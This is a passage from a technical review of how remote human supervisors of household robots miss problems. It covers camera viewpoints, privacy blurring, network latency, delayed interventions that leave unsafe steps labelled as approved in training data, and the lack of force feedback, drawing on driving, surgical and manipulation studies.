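The times cover only successful attempts, which makes the external view look better than it was. Its time of 16.9 seconds at the light switch comes from about 16 successes in 200 attempts, and no novice succeeded. Operators often lost track of where the robot was after it turned around.

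The dropped object is the closest of these tasks to the problem of silence. Recovering it took 20.3 seconds on average with the ordinary first-person view, 15.1 with the external view and 11.1 with SPOT. The operators were controlling the robot themselves, and after a few of the 20 attempts they must have been expecting the drop. A supervisor who is only watching a policy has less reason to look down and might take longer or never notice, although the experiment did not test this. The same caution applies to the object off to the side, because the operators knew there was an object to find. In that task, the ordinary view added just under a second of searching, compared with 0.1 seconds for SPOT.

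Removing SPOT's features one at a time showed that they help with different tasks. Narrowing the operators' view raised the time for the two-object task from 9.8 to 14.1 seconds, because they lost sight of one object while dealing with the other. Removing stabilization raised the time for that task only to 10.6 seconds, but raised the time for the light switch task from 11.5 to 18.4 seconds. Fang and colleagues have not yet tested whether policies trained on data collected with the wider view perform better.

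Zaman and colleagues studied how operators steer a camera rather than how much the camera covers. Seventeen people guided a four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze, photographing circles on the walls, in 204 total runs. The robot had a low camera fixed to its body and a higher one that could pan and tilt. Participants aimed the higher camera with a joystick or by moving their heads, and drove the robot with joysticks or by walking on a treadmill.

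For people driving with joysticks, guiding the camera by head cut the average time from 258 to 178 seconds and wall contacts from 6.1 to 2.8 per run. On the treadmill, it cut the time from 282 to 214 seconds but barely changed wall contacts, from 5.1 to 5.0. Switches between the two cameras fell from about seven per run to fewer than two. Some of the joystick drivers' improvement may be due to an awkward baseline, since people who used joysticks for everything had to press a button to change between moving the robot and moving the camera. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that a different layout could have reduced this disadvantage.

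Participants photographed about 99 percent or more of the circles in every condition, while the robot touched the walls roughly three to six times per run. Someone who scored these runs only by the circles would have rated nearly all of them as successes, despite the contact with the walls. The contact counts don't distinguish walls that participants failed to see from walls they saw and steered into.

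### The price of a better view

An external camera can show the whole robot, including an elbow that the head camera would miss, but operators grasp less precisely with it. In the two-object task, they needed an average of 3.1 grasp attempts with the external view, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary first-person view and 2.1 for SPOT. The best position for an external camera also depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues had robot operators perform four simulated tasks from 30 viewpoints on a hemisphere around the work, and analyzed usable data from 23 of the 35 participants. For driving through an opening, views from the front and back worked well, but views from a band running over the opening from side to side worked badly. For crossing a ridge, high views were good and low views from behind were the worst. Each combination of task and viewpoint rests on only about four scores, so the boundaries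 between good and bad positions are rough. Still, a single camera fixed to a kitchen ceiling will probably suit some of the robot's tasks better than others.

Adding several views at once creates more work for the operator. In *Understanding Control Frames in Multi-Camera Robot Telemanipulation*, Praveena, Molina and colleagues gave 24 people three views of a simulated arm doing household tasks. Moving a hand to the right could move the arm right in one view and left in another. Participants completed more of the tasks when the controls changed to match the view in use. But when they had to select that view with a button, some forgot while absorbed in the task, and they hit or dropped things as a result. *A Flexible Framework for Virtual Omnidirectional Vision to Improve Operator Situation Awareness* (Oehler and von Stryk, 2021) notes that operators mostly watch the main camera and often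 miss changes in the others. Operators may therefore still miss a hazard that an extra camera shows.

With wide lenses, operators don't have to switch views, but the distortion makes distances and directions hard to judge. Oehler and von Stryk correct this with software that computes undistorted views from two fish-eye lenses, which together cover every direction around the robot. The robot computes these views and sends only the part of the scene the operator chooses, which saves bandwidth but again limits what the operator sees. Bandwidth was also a problem for Vannini and colleagues. Their first radios had trouble transmitting through walls. Lower-frequency replacements penetrated better but carried less data, and the team's first method of sending images and three-dimensional maps worked only with a clear line of sight. They ended up sending a copy of the robot's computer screen.

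Comfort also matters if a person has to watch for a whole shift. In a study by Fang and colleagues, ten participants rated comfort on a five-point scale, giving the ordinary first-person headset view 1.4, SPOT 4.0 and the external view 4.8. Of the arrangements tested, the evidence best supports a stabilized, wide stereo view for a single operator who must handle objects, provided the network can carry it.

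A second robot can supply an external view wherever the first one goes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, operators sent robots into the plant in pairs, with one filming while the other turned door handles and valves. According to Xiao and colleagues, working in pairs has since become a recognized best practice for dismantling nuclear sites. Operators still try to avoid it, because two crews find it hard to coordinate and one person running both robots becomes frustrated. In 2014, an experienced operator declined a second robot and damaged a machine worth more than $500,000, because the operator could not see that the robot was about to exceed its abilities. The wreck weighed 150 kilograms and stayed in the way of other robots until one could be modified to take it apart.

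The second robot can also cause an accident. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an underwater robot that had just fitted a cap on the leak bumped into the robot observing it and then struck the cap. Crews took several more days to remove, repair and refit the cap. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the second robot and its crew with a tethered drone that chooses its own viewpoint, so one person can run both machines. Their proposal is plausible for a disaster site but less so for a family kitchen.

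### Blurring people for privacy

A home robot's cameras may leave some things out on purpose. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X says that it can blur people so that NEO's remote operator cannot see them, and that owners can define zones the robot must not enter. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes blurring only as something the robot can "potentially" do.

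A blurred person might still appear as a patch in the picture, but the operator may not be able to tell whether a child is reaching toward the gripper or an older person is losing their balance. Stopping the robot matters a great deal at those moments. A no-go zone that keeps the robot out of the bedroom removes less, but the operator may have no warning that someone is about to walk out.

*The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) examined this conflict a decade earlier. The researchers asked 50 people what concerned them about a teleoperated robot at home, before revealing that the survey was about privacy. Privacy came up in 22 of the answers and harm to people or property in 18. The researchers then tried four filters that alter the whole image. One blurred it, one kept only outlines, one replaced small regions with patches of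 their average color, and the last did the same but also shifted those colors to their opposites.

Each filter can remove safety information along with private information. A blur strong enough to make a bank statement illegible would also hide the label that distinguishes bleach from juice. A spill with no sharp edge could vanish from an outline drawing, and the color-shifting filter would turn a red warning light blue-green. Butler and colleagues found a filter that balanced privacy and usefulness for the task they studied, and a high-privacy filter hindered operators less as they gained experience. Practice may have taught operators to do the task with less information, but they still couldn't see a warning that the filter had removed.

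Filtering also matters for training if the robot keeps the original video. The policy could then learn from clear images of a child's hand near the gripper, recorded with no objection from an operator who saw only a blur. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as telling owners they can opt out of helping to improve NEO, which would presumably keep such footage out of the training data.

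## How does delay hide a problem until it is too late?

Video reaches a remote operator late, even from a camera that covers the whole kitchen. By the time a dangerous movement appears on the screen, the robot has been making it for a while, and it continues while the operator reacts and the command travels back. The record contains no intervention for that period, so a learning method may treat everything the robot did during it as approved.

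### Where the time goes

The delay starts at the camera, which can take up to 50 milliseconds to capture an event if it takes 20 pictures a second. Encoding, transmission and display add more delay, and engineers call the total, from the camera's lens to the operator's screen, glass-to-glass latency. More time then passes while the operator reacts, the command travels back, the robot's software processes it and the arm brakes.

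Published latency figures measure different parts of the total delay, and may cover one direction or the round trip. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports glass-to-glass latency and network round-trip time, and considers how slowly the car's steering responds. None of these measures includes the operator's reaction time.

The robot's own share is easy to overlook. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which collects robot training data on a large scale, writes the delay between a command and the matching picture as

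T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max(T_i) + T_video.

T_ctrl is the time the command takes to reach the robot, T_proc is the delay from processing it, and T_video is the delay of the returning picture. T_i is the time body part i takes to respond. The formula uses the largest T_i because the other parts have to wait for the slowest one that the task needs. In the team's experience, this is usually the gripper, the waist or the base. The team also found that some smoothing filters take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but delay the motion by more than 200 milliseconds at certain movement frequencies. A company that timed only its software would miss this lag, which could also delay a stop command that passes through the same filter.

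### How far the hand travels

Suppose a robot's hand is moving toward a glass at 0.5 meters per second. The video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, the operator takes an assumed 1.0 second to react, and the command takes another 250 milliseconds. Before the hand begins to stop, it travels

0.5 × (0.25 + 1.0 + 0.25) = 0.75 meters.

The table compares this with a connection that takes 150 milliseconds each way.

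| Stage | Distance at 250 ms each way | Distance at 150 ms each way |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the screen | 12.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Operator reacts | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Command reaches the robot | 12.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Total before braking | 75 cm | 65 cm |

The faster connection shortens the distance the hand travels by only 10 centimeters, and even a connection with no delay would leave 50. Halving the hand's speed would shorten it by 37.5 centimeters. Braking at 2 meters per second squared adds another 6 centimeters.

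With the slower connection, the operator cannot interrupt anything that is over within 1.5 seconds of its first visible sign. A glass that falls from a 90-centimeter counter reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, so an operator who waits to see it fall can't save it. The operator can still prevent the fall if they see two seconds ahead that the arm will hit the glass, but acting that early sometimes means stopping movements that would have done no harm.

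One second is also a reasonable assumption only for someone who is already watching the right picture. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) counts the time people need to reorient themselves as part of the delay, and cites a warning by Cummings and colleagues that requiring a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds would be unsafe. Poor video can slow the reaction further. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which people took significantly longer to react when the picture was heavily compressed. Compressing video to get it across the network sooner may therefore save less time overall, because slower reactions can offset some of the gain.

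### Company figures and the 300-millisecond limit

A March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office gives these one-way latencies for robotaxi and other autonomous-vehicle companies. They apply to remote assistance, not direct remote driving. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | – |
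| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Worst-case latency matters because a hazard may arise when the connection is slow. If the robot hand in the example had May Mobility's typical latency in both directions, it would travel at most 64 centimeters before braking. At the company's worst-case latency, it would travel a meter.

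The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warns that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. The office says Markey is preparing legislation to set standards for this latency.

The 300-millisecond figure comes from a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier, Philipp Wintersberger and colleagues, which Neumeier (2023) reprints in the thesis *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*. Twenty-eight licensed drivers with no specific training in remote driving used a simulator with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked, all without other traffic. They did each task with 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of delay added in each direction, or 0, 300 and 600 milliseconds round trip.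 The simulator itself added about 66 milliseconds to the round trip.

In the slalom, participants' median speed fell from 20 kilometers per hour without added delay to 18 with the smaller delay and 15 with the larger one. Their position on the road also varied more, but only the difference between no delay and the larger delay was significant. Delay did not significantly affect parking. The researchers advised keeping round-trip latency below 300 milliseconds.

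Senator Markey's office, however, cites this limit alongside one-way figures. Motional's round trip totals 380 milliseconds. If Waymo's latency is the same in both directions, its round trip is about 300 milliseconds for the American centers and 500 for those abroad. The experiment tested steering, so none of this shows that these companies' remote assistance is dangerous. We can also learn little from it about supervision, because nobody had to spot a pedestrian or a sliding glass.

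Other control experiments give similar but rough results. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 people with delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds and found that performance held steady up to 300 milliseconds. But the delay researchers set can be much shorter than the delay people experience. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 milliseconds to a driving simulator, then measured how long a steering command took to show on the screen. It took about 413 milliseconds even with no added delay, so their participants drove with total delays of roughly 500 or 700 milliseconds.

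### A frozen picture of a calm kitchen

Delay also varies from one picture to the next, which engineers call jitter. If one picture takes 100 milliseconds to arrive and the next takes 400, a smoothly moving hand seems to pause and then jump. Software can even this out by briefly holding pictures back before showing them, but this increases the overall delay. An operator used to jumps in the video may mistake a real jerk of the robot's arm for a network problem.

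When pictures go missing, the display may keep showing the last one that arrived. At 20 pictures a second, losing 20 in a row freezes the view for a second, during which a hand moving at 0.5 meters per second travels half a meter. If the last picture shows the hand well away from the glass, the robot seems to have paused there. On a busy street, the operator would notice the freeze because the traffic would appear to stop too. But little moves in a kitchen except the robot, so a frozen picture can look identical to a live picture of a robot at rest.

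A running clock on the robot's video, or a warning when pictures stop arriving, would let the operator distinguish the two. Vay's remote driving stations display the current latency, according to *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025). Without such a display, people seem to judge delay poorly. In the 2019 experiment, 9 of the 28 participants blamed unpredictable delays after driving with the larger constant delay, and 3 did so after driving with no added delay.

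Uneven connections are common outside the laboratory. Neumeier concluded from measurements on German roads that mobile networks could support remote driving in principle, but varied too much to support it at all times. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people operated robots from about 10,000 kilometers away. Latency averaged about one second and sometimes rose higher. The average doesn't show how long the worst freeze lasted, or whether the robot was moving at the time.

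### Noticing a hazard and stopping in time

Most latency experiments measure how well people steer. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues came closer to testing hazard perception, because their 25 participants met rolling obstacles, swerving cars and pedestrians who crossed unexpectedly. The estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a 31 percent lower rate to one more than seven times as high. Drivers made significantly more steering corrections with the longer delay. A crash count doesn't show whether a driver missed the pedestrian or saw the pedestrian and braked too late.

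*CAESAR* (2026) measured how long people in a mixed-reality search-and-rescue task spent in areas with fire or poison. Delays of up to 62 milliseconds did not consistently increase this time, though they may have made people less consistent in avoiding those areas. These delays are well below every figure in Senator Markey's report, so the result is only slightly reassuring.

The clearest evidence comes from real roads, where Hans and Adamy studied 25 people learning to drive Vay's cars remotely in Las Vegas, over more than 14,000 kilometers. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when the remote driver made a mistake. The study covers 183 of these takeovers, 35 of which happened because the remote driver braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light.

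Drivers with less than 200 kilometers of experience accounted for 27 of the 35. In 25 of those 27 cases, the remote driver had recognized the sign or light and called it out, but still did not brake adequately. In the other two, the driver was paying attention to other road users and did not react. The researchers suggest that the drivers had not yet adapted to working without the usual physical sensations of driving. They didn't isolate the effect of latency, and they excluded takeovers caused by technical failures.

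Practice helped drivers stop in time. Beginners reacted to a sign but failed to stop in time about once every 165 kilometers at speeds of 6 miles per hour or more, compared with once every 1,270 kilometers for more experienced drivers. Practice may also help a kitchen supervisor, whose task is harder in one respect because a robot's mistakes, unlike stop signs, don't stay in the same place. The spoken warnings also suggest a way to separate noticing a problem from acting on it. A recording of the operator's voice could show that the operator spotted the problem before the takeover appears in the robot's record.

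### Robot arms at a distance

For fine work, robot arms may need faster connections than cars do. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* timed operators as they moved a simulated robot hand to a target as quickly as they could, with ten trials per condition. For a 2-centimeter target, the average time was about 13 seconds without extra delay, 26 seconds with an extra 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with an extra 800 milliseconds. Operators overshot the target, waited for the picture to catch up and moved back. Once the delay fell below about 100 milliseconds, further reductions helped less.

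The policy can then learn the operators' detours. In a separate test, the team trained policies on demonstrations with detours, and the policies kept about 90 percent of the extra distance. Delay can therefore both postpone human corrections and make them worse. Methods that treat every correction as good, as the espresso robot's training did, would also learn the operators' hesitations.

Operators can compensate for delay by moving slowly. In *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026), an operator working through a long delay had to slow down to avoid failing the task or damaging the surroundings, because the operator could not know where the robot's hand would end up. A supervisor watching a policy control the robot doesn't set the pace, unless the designers provide a way to slow the policy down when the connection gets worse.

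### Fifteen unsafe steps

In the example of the hand moving toward the glass, the robot might store ten records a second. The movement becomes unsafe at step 21. The operator notices and reacts normally, and the takeover reaches the robot 1.5 seconds later, at step 36. Steps 21 to 35 are all unsafe, but the record lists them under "no intervention". Ten of these 15 steps come from the operator's reaction time and five from the connection delay.

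A program can correct this by counting back from the takeover and changing the labels. Expert Intervention Learning uses a fixed window, which was 15 steps in its car experiments and would fit this case exactly. The same window would leave five unsafe steps labeled good if the total delay were 2 seconds, and would label five acceptable steps bad if it were 1 second. If the robot logged which picture was on the operator's screen when the operator pressed the button, and when the command arrived, the program could calculate how much of the delay came from the connection, and only the operator's reaction time would remain uncertain.

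Zhu and colleagues allow for delays of different lengths. They model an expert who intervenes when the errors over a recent stretch add up to more than a tolerance, α. This tolerance is low for an attentive expert and high for a distracted or trusting one. After intervening, experts roughly estimate their own α. The method then compares a stretch that ended in an intervention with one that had none, and treats the first as worse only if its α was at least as high as the other's.

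For example, suppose the first stretch ended in an intervention at α = 5 and the second was silent at α = 3. The first must have contained more than 5 units of error and the second no more than 3, so the first was worse. If the silent stretch instead had α = 8, it could have contained 7 units of error, so its silence would not show that it was better. The method therefore gives more weight to an attentive expert's silence. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, it produced fewer crashes than methods that ignored delay. It still depends on people noticing the errors and judging how late they intervene.

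Counting back from a takeover is impossible when no takeover happened. Suppose the robot's hand brushes the glass, which wobbles for a second and settles. By the time the operator is ready to press the button, there is nothing left to stop, so the robot carries on and the whole event stays labeled "no intervention". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe steps can occur in runs that never trigger an intervention. While collecting their own data, they also saw experts fail to react in time, or take over too late to prevent a crash.

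Corrections from other runs may help. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) runs later versions of a robot's policy on the images from its uncorrected steps and compares the actions they output. Where those versions agree closely, the method trains the policy toward a range of actions around the newest version's output, rather than toward the robot's original action. On a real tomato-picking task, this raised the success rate from 40 to 80 percent with the same amount of human feedback.

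Later versions of the policy improve because they have learned from human corrections. If an operator once stopped the hand before it reached the glass, a later policy might apply that correction to the run with the wobble. If every brush against a glass ended before anyone could interrupt it, later versions have no such correction to learn from. Li and colleagues warn that several versions of a policy can share the same error, so their agreement doesn't prove that the new label is right.

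### Predictive displays and automatic stops

A predictive display is meant to offset the delay by showing the operator where things should be by now. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) describes earlier work that displayed a vehicle's predicted position to illustrate the latency. For a robot arm, the display might draw a transparent second arm half a second ahead of the video. This is fairly easy when the operator controls the arm, because the computer already has the commands that are on their way. When a policy controls the arm, the prediction also requires the policy's planned movement.

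The prediction is least reliable when the robot touches something. A transparent arm showing the predicted movement can reach the glass on screen, but whether the real glass slides, tips or sticks depends on its weight and the friction beneath it. An operator who stays silent because the predicted movement looks safe has judged only the prediction, and that judgment may not apply to what actually happens.

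*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also predicts how other road users will move. When a self-driving car asks a remote operator whether it can turn before the cross-traffic arrives, the right answer may change from "turn" to "yield" before the reply takes effect. The operator's display therefore colors the scene by the probability of a collision at the time the reply takes effect. In simulations, which also simulated human decision times, this cut the collision rate to as little as a ninth of that for a system that ignored latency. However, the calculation assumes a statistical model of how obstacles move, considers only the closest obstacle, and leaves out anything the car's sensors have not detected, such as a hidden child.

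An automatic stop doesn't need the operator to react. One test case from VALU3S, a European project on the safety of automated systems, requires a vehicle to stop when driving commands arrive 150 milliseconds late. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars have a similar fallback, typically pulling off the road if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. These fallbacks protect against a failing connection but not against the operator's reaction time. In the example, a robot with a delay of just under 150 milliseconds each way would keep running, and its hand would still travel almost 65 centimeters before an operator could begin to stop it. Stopping can also be unsafe, for instance when the robot is holding a pan over a flame.

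A robot could instead stop on its own when it detects a problem, which avoids both the network delay and the operator's reaction time, but only if its detector recognizes the problem. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested a learned failure detector from a rival method on two robot tasks in which failures were hard to see. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.33 for inserting a memory module and 0.25 for folding a towel, where 1 would be perfect. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.33 would mean the detector missed two-thirds of the failures and two-thirds of its alarms were false. Force sensors in the hand might catch some of these failures sooner, since a motor can register contact with a glass before any image of it reaches the operator.

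## What goes unnoticed without force and touch?

If the kitchen robot caught the sliding glass and lifted it, the picture would look much the same whether its fingers pressed with 3 newtons or 30 (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). A person holding the glass would feel the difference at once, and would also feel the glass begin to slip before it visibly moved.

| What a person feels | What a picture may show | What it leaves out |
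|---|---|---|
| Grip force | Dents in a soft object | The force on a rigid object |
| Slip | An object moving in the fingers | The first tiny movements |
| Jamming | A part that stops moving | How hard the robot is still pushing |
| Stiffness | How far something gives | Differences between objects that barely give |
| Vibration | Shaking, if it is large | The fine buzz of a loose screw |
| Temperature | Steam or a glowing burner | A hot pan handle |
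| Pressure on a person or on tissue | A flinch, or paler skin | Pressure under clothing, or harm that appears later |

*FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists weak contact, excessive pressure and jamming as hard to infer from images. *EgoPhys* (2026), which describes software that estimates force from head-camera video, notes that the visible effects of contact are often subtle and confined to a small area around the gripper.

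People who can't feel an object tend to squeeze it harder. Trute, Alijani and Erden (2024), in *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery*, describe an experiment in which researchers numbed participants' hands. The participants still didn't let objects slip, but they gripped them with more force, a change that someone counting only dropped objects would have missed.

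### A millimeter that adds 50 newtons

A spring is a simple model of an object that the robot presses:

F = kx.

The force on a surface equals its stiffness times how far it gives. Suppose a robot is sliding a plate into a dish rack and the plate catches on the frame. If the stiffness is 50 newtons per millimeter, pushing 1 millimeter further adds 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. A sponge with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimeter would have to give by 10 centimeters to produce the same force, and anyone watching would notice.

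In the earlier camera example, each pixel of the compressed video covered 1.8 millimeters at arm's length, so the plate's extra movement would span about half a pixel. If the hand moves at 10 millimeters per second, the 50 newtons build up in a tenth of a second, too fast for the operator to react even over a perfect connection.

Soft fingertips reduce the problem because they also give way. The combined stiffness of two springs in a row is given by 1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂. If a fingertip with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimeter presses on the same plate, an extra millimeter adds only about 4.5 newtons. Most of the bending then happens in the fingertip, where a close camera may pick it up. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) describes software that estimates force from the visible bending of a gripper. Its average error was 0.91 newtons, compared with 4.20 for estimates from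 the gripper's motor current. An image can therefore contain force information that an operator would struggle to read by eye.

### Surgeons at a console

Much of the evidence on missing touch comes from robot-assisted surgery, because the surgeon sits at a console and works from a picture. In *Multi-Modal Haptic Feedback for Grip Force Reduction in Robotic Surgery*, six people moving small pegs by hand gripped them with an average of 0.88 newtons. Fifteen people doing the same task with an older da Vinci surgical robot, without haptic feedback, averaged 2.78 newtons. The two groups also differed in that one used fingers and the other used instruments. In *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison by switching the feedback on and off for the same six people. Their average grip on grains of puffed rice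 was 2.14 newtons without feedback and 0.63 with it.

*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 studies of surgical robots with and without feedback that the operator could feel. It reports each benefit as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. Values above 0.8 count as large. Feedback reduced average force by 0.83 and peak force by 0.69. The effect on force was 0.98 for people without surgical training, but 0.15 for surgeons with years of experience in the procedure, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Feedback had no significant effect on force in cutting tasks.

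Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci 5, a surgical robot launched in the United States in 2024, has sensors in some of its instruments that measure pushing and pulling at the tip. The surgeon's hand controls reproduce those forces, but not grip force. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to sew with or without the feedback. Average force was 1.96 newtons with feedback and 2.53 without, and the average number of errors was 0.44 with feedback and 0.88 without. Sutures also broke and frayed less often with feedback, but overall time did not differ significantly.

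The evidence from real operations is weaker. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. Median force fell from 1.79 newtons with feedback off to 1.32 on the highest setting. But the surgeons chose the settings themselves and may have chosen higher ones for more delicate work. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) studied 13 rectal operations by one expert. With one instrument, the median peak force was 36.19 newtons with feedback off and 10.06 on the medium setting. The three operations without feedback came first, so practice with the new robot could explain some of the drop.

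Intuitive employees co-wrote the suturing and chest-surgery studies. Neither the chest nor the rectal study linked lower force to better recovery. The company's *A Study to Understand the Utility of the Force Feedback Instruments*, an observational study with a target of 200 patients, was still recruiting in February 2026.

### Paper cups, gears and light bulbs

Household objects show the trade-off between crushing and dropping. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people, nearly all new to teleoperation, to move a paper cup with two robot hands. Participants wore a headset that showed the workspace and, in some trials, the force at each fingertip, either as a color on the finger or as an arrow. A trial failed if the participant dropped the cup, creased it or didn't set it upright. Each condition had 45 trials.

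| Force display | Success | Cup creased | Cup dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Color | 31.1% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Arrow | 35.6% | 13.3% | 51.1% |

With the arrows, participants creased far fewer cups but dropped somewhat more, perhaps because they held the cups too loosely. The difference in overall success was not statistically significant. The task was hard enough that most trials failed in every condition.

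A policy can learn to use excessive force from an operator's demonstrations. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) describes a handheld controller that locks when the robot's gripper touches something and converts any further squeezing into a force command. In a simulated packing task, operators gripped a light bulb with 5.66 newtons when they had this feedback and 18.46 when they didn't. The policy trained on the demonstrations without feedback exceeded the bulb's breaking limit of 10 newtons in every run. Corrections from people who can't feel the grip could teach a policy the same fault.

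Other studies found smaller or less consistent gains:

- In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembled gears successfully in 85 of 100 attempts without a display of force and touch, and in 93 of 100 with one.
- Nine people in *ViHaTeleop* (2026) did better with touch feedback on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points, but took longer on tasks with several stages.
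- *HapCompass* (2026) tested feedback that indicates the direction of a force. It gave the lowest peak force for inserting a USB plug, but success was 98.3 percent both with it and with ordinary controller feedback.
- In *ACE-F* (2025), force feedback made little difference when people collected demonstrations of lifting a block. It helped most with wiping a table, where they had to regulate how hard they pressed.
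- *DexTeleop-0* (2026) found that the benefit of force-aware assistance depended on the task and the stage, and did not establish a benefit for every operator.

Feedback seems to matter most when a task requires a particular amount of force or steady contact. In *FACTR* (2025), operators without force feedback often lost contact while tilting an object or lifting a box with two arms.

### Judging force by eye

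Some surgeons argue that experience makes force feedback unnecessary. Trute and colleagues describe several visual cues an expert can use. For example, bowel tissue turns paler where an instrument grasps it, and the round highlights on wet tissue become a sharp white line when the tissue stretches. They also cite studies in which the lack of touch did not worsen surgeons' performance or increase tissue injury. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* reports a test in which 25 surgeons, without touch feedback, searched membranes for a metal clip hidden in one quarter. Of the experts, 67 percent chose the correct quarter, compared with 37 percent of the others and the 25 percent expected from guessing. The experts did better than chance, but a third of them still chose the wrong quarter.

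Under the spring model, such skill should work only when the observer can see x, the distance that something gives, and knows k, its stiffness, well enough to estimate the force. A surgeon who has handled the same kind of tissue hundreds of times has a good idea of its stiffness. A home-robot operator who sees an unfamiliar plastic container dent by 3 millimeters on camera doesn't know whether the robot is pressing hard or the container is flimsy. With a drinking glass, even knowing the stiffness wouldn't help, because the glass gives too little to see.

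Experts also find some forces easier to judge than others. Trute and colleagues suggest that pulling tissue sideways is easier to see than gripping it, because a grip may not move the tissue and the tool hides the point of contact. Kneuertz and colleagues add that steady forces are harder to see than changing ones. An operator would face both difficulties if a robot held a person's wrist too tightly while helping them stand, because the grip would be steady and the robot's hand would cover the skin.

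### Watching a policy without feeling it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were controlling the robot. There is little evidence about people who only watch a policy, and none of the experiments above tested whether a supervisor notices when a policy uses too much force. This is probably harder for a supervisor, who doesn't know what the policy has commanded. An operator who keeps closing their hand after the gripper has touched a cup at least knows that they are asking for more force.

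The closest experiment used human hands. In *Visual estimation of the force applied by another person*, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2022) showed 600 people videos of a finger pressing a rubbery cube with about 10, 20 or 29 newtons and asked them to rate the force from 0 to 100. Viewers relied mainly on how much the finger and hand trembled. In half the videos, the actors deliberately shook their hands while pressing, and this affected the ratings more than the real force did. The depth of the dent had very little effect. Ujitoko and Kawabe suggest that viewers took a deep dent to mean the cube was soft.

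This is discouraging for robot supervision, because motors don't tremble with effort as muscles do. A robot could press very hard without visible strain, and one with a jerky controller could appear to press hard while barely touching anything. But these viewers were untrained, and a supervisor might learn to judge a particular robot's force by watching it. In *Effect of Visual Information on Active Touch During Mirror Visual Feedback*, people could tell soft pads from hard ones by watching a video of a hand pressing them, so seeing deformation helps people judge softness.

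A person supervising a robot may lack touch feedback even when the equipment can provide it. In He and colleagues' system, the operator holds a "leader" arm that controls the robot's arm and can relay its contact forces. While the policy is in control, however, the leader arm follows the policy's commands and doesn't relay those forces, so the operator has to recognize abnormal contact without force feedback. The researchers chose this design to make takeovers smoother and reduce vibration.

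The system then trains a small program that corrects the policy's movements. When the operator did not intervene, the target correction is zero and the label is 0, meaning no correction is needed. The program receives readings from a force sensor at the robot's wrist, so if the operator missed a jam, the program would learn that the force of a jam requires no correction. The method still raised average success on four tasks from 73.75 to 85 percent, so any wrong labels didn't cancel its benefit, though success in wiping a vase doesn't show how hard the robot pressed on it.

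*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) describes an interface that lets a person make gentle corrections while the policy keeps running, and He and colleagues note that it provides force feedback. A person holding such an interface might feel trouble early. The 2025 study reports that corrections improved success at flipping books and assembling belts, but this doesn't show whether people noticed hidden forces sooner.

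### When the push comes back late

Sending the robot's forces back to the operator's hand is an obvious remedy, but it can make the robot shake if the connection is delayed. Suppose an operator moves a handle forward at 10 millimeters per second for one second, pressing the robot's finger into a cushion with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimeter, and then pulls back at the same speed. With no delay, the operator's hand puts in 50 millijoules of energy while pushing and gets the same amount back while pulling away.

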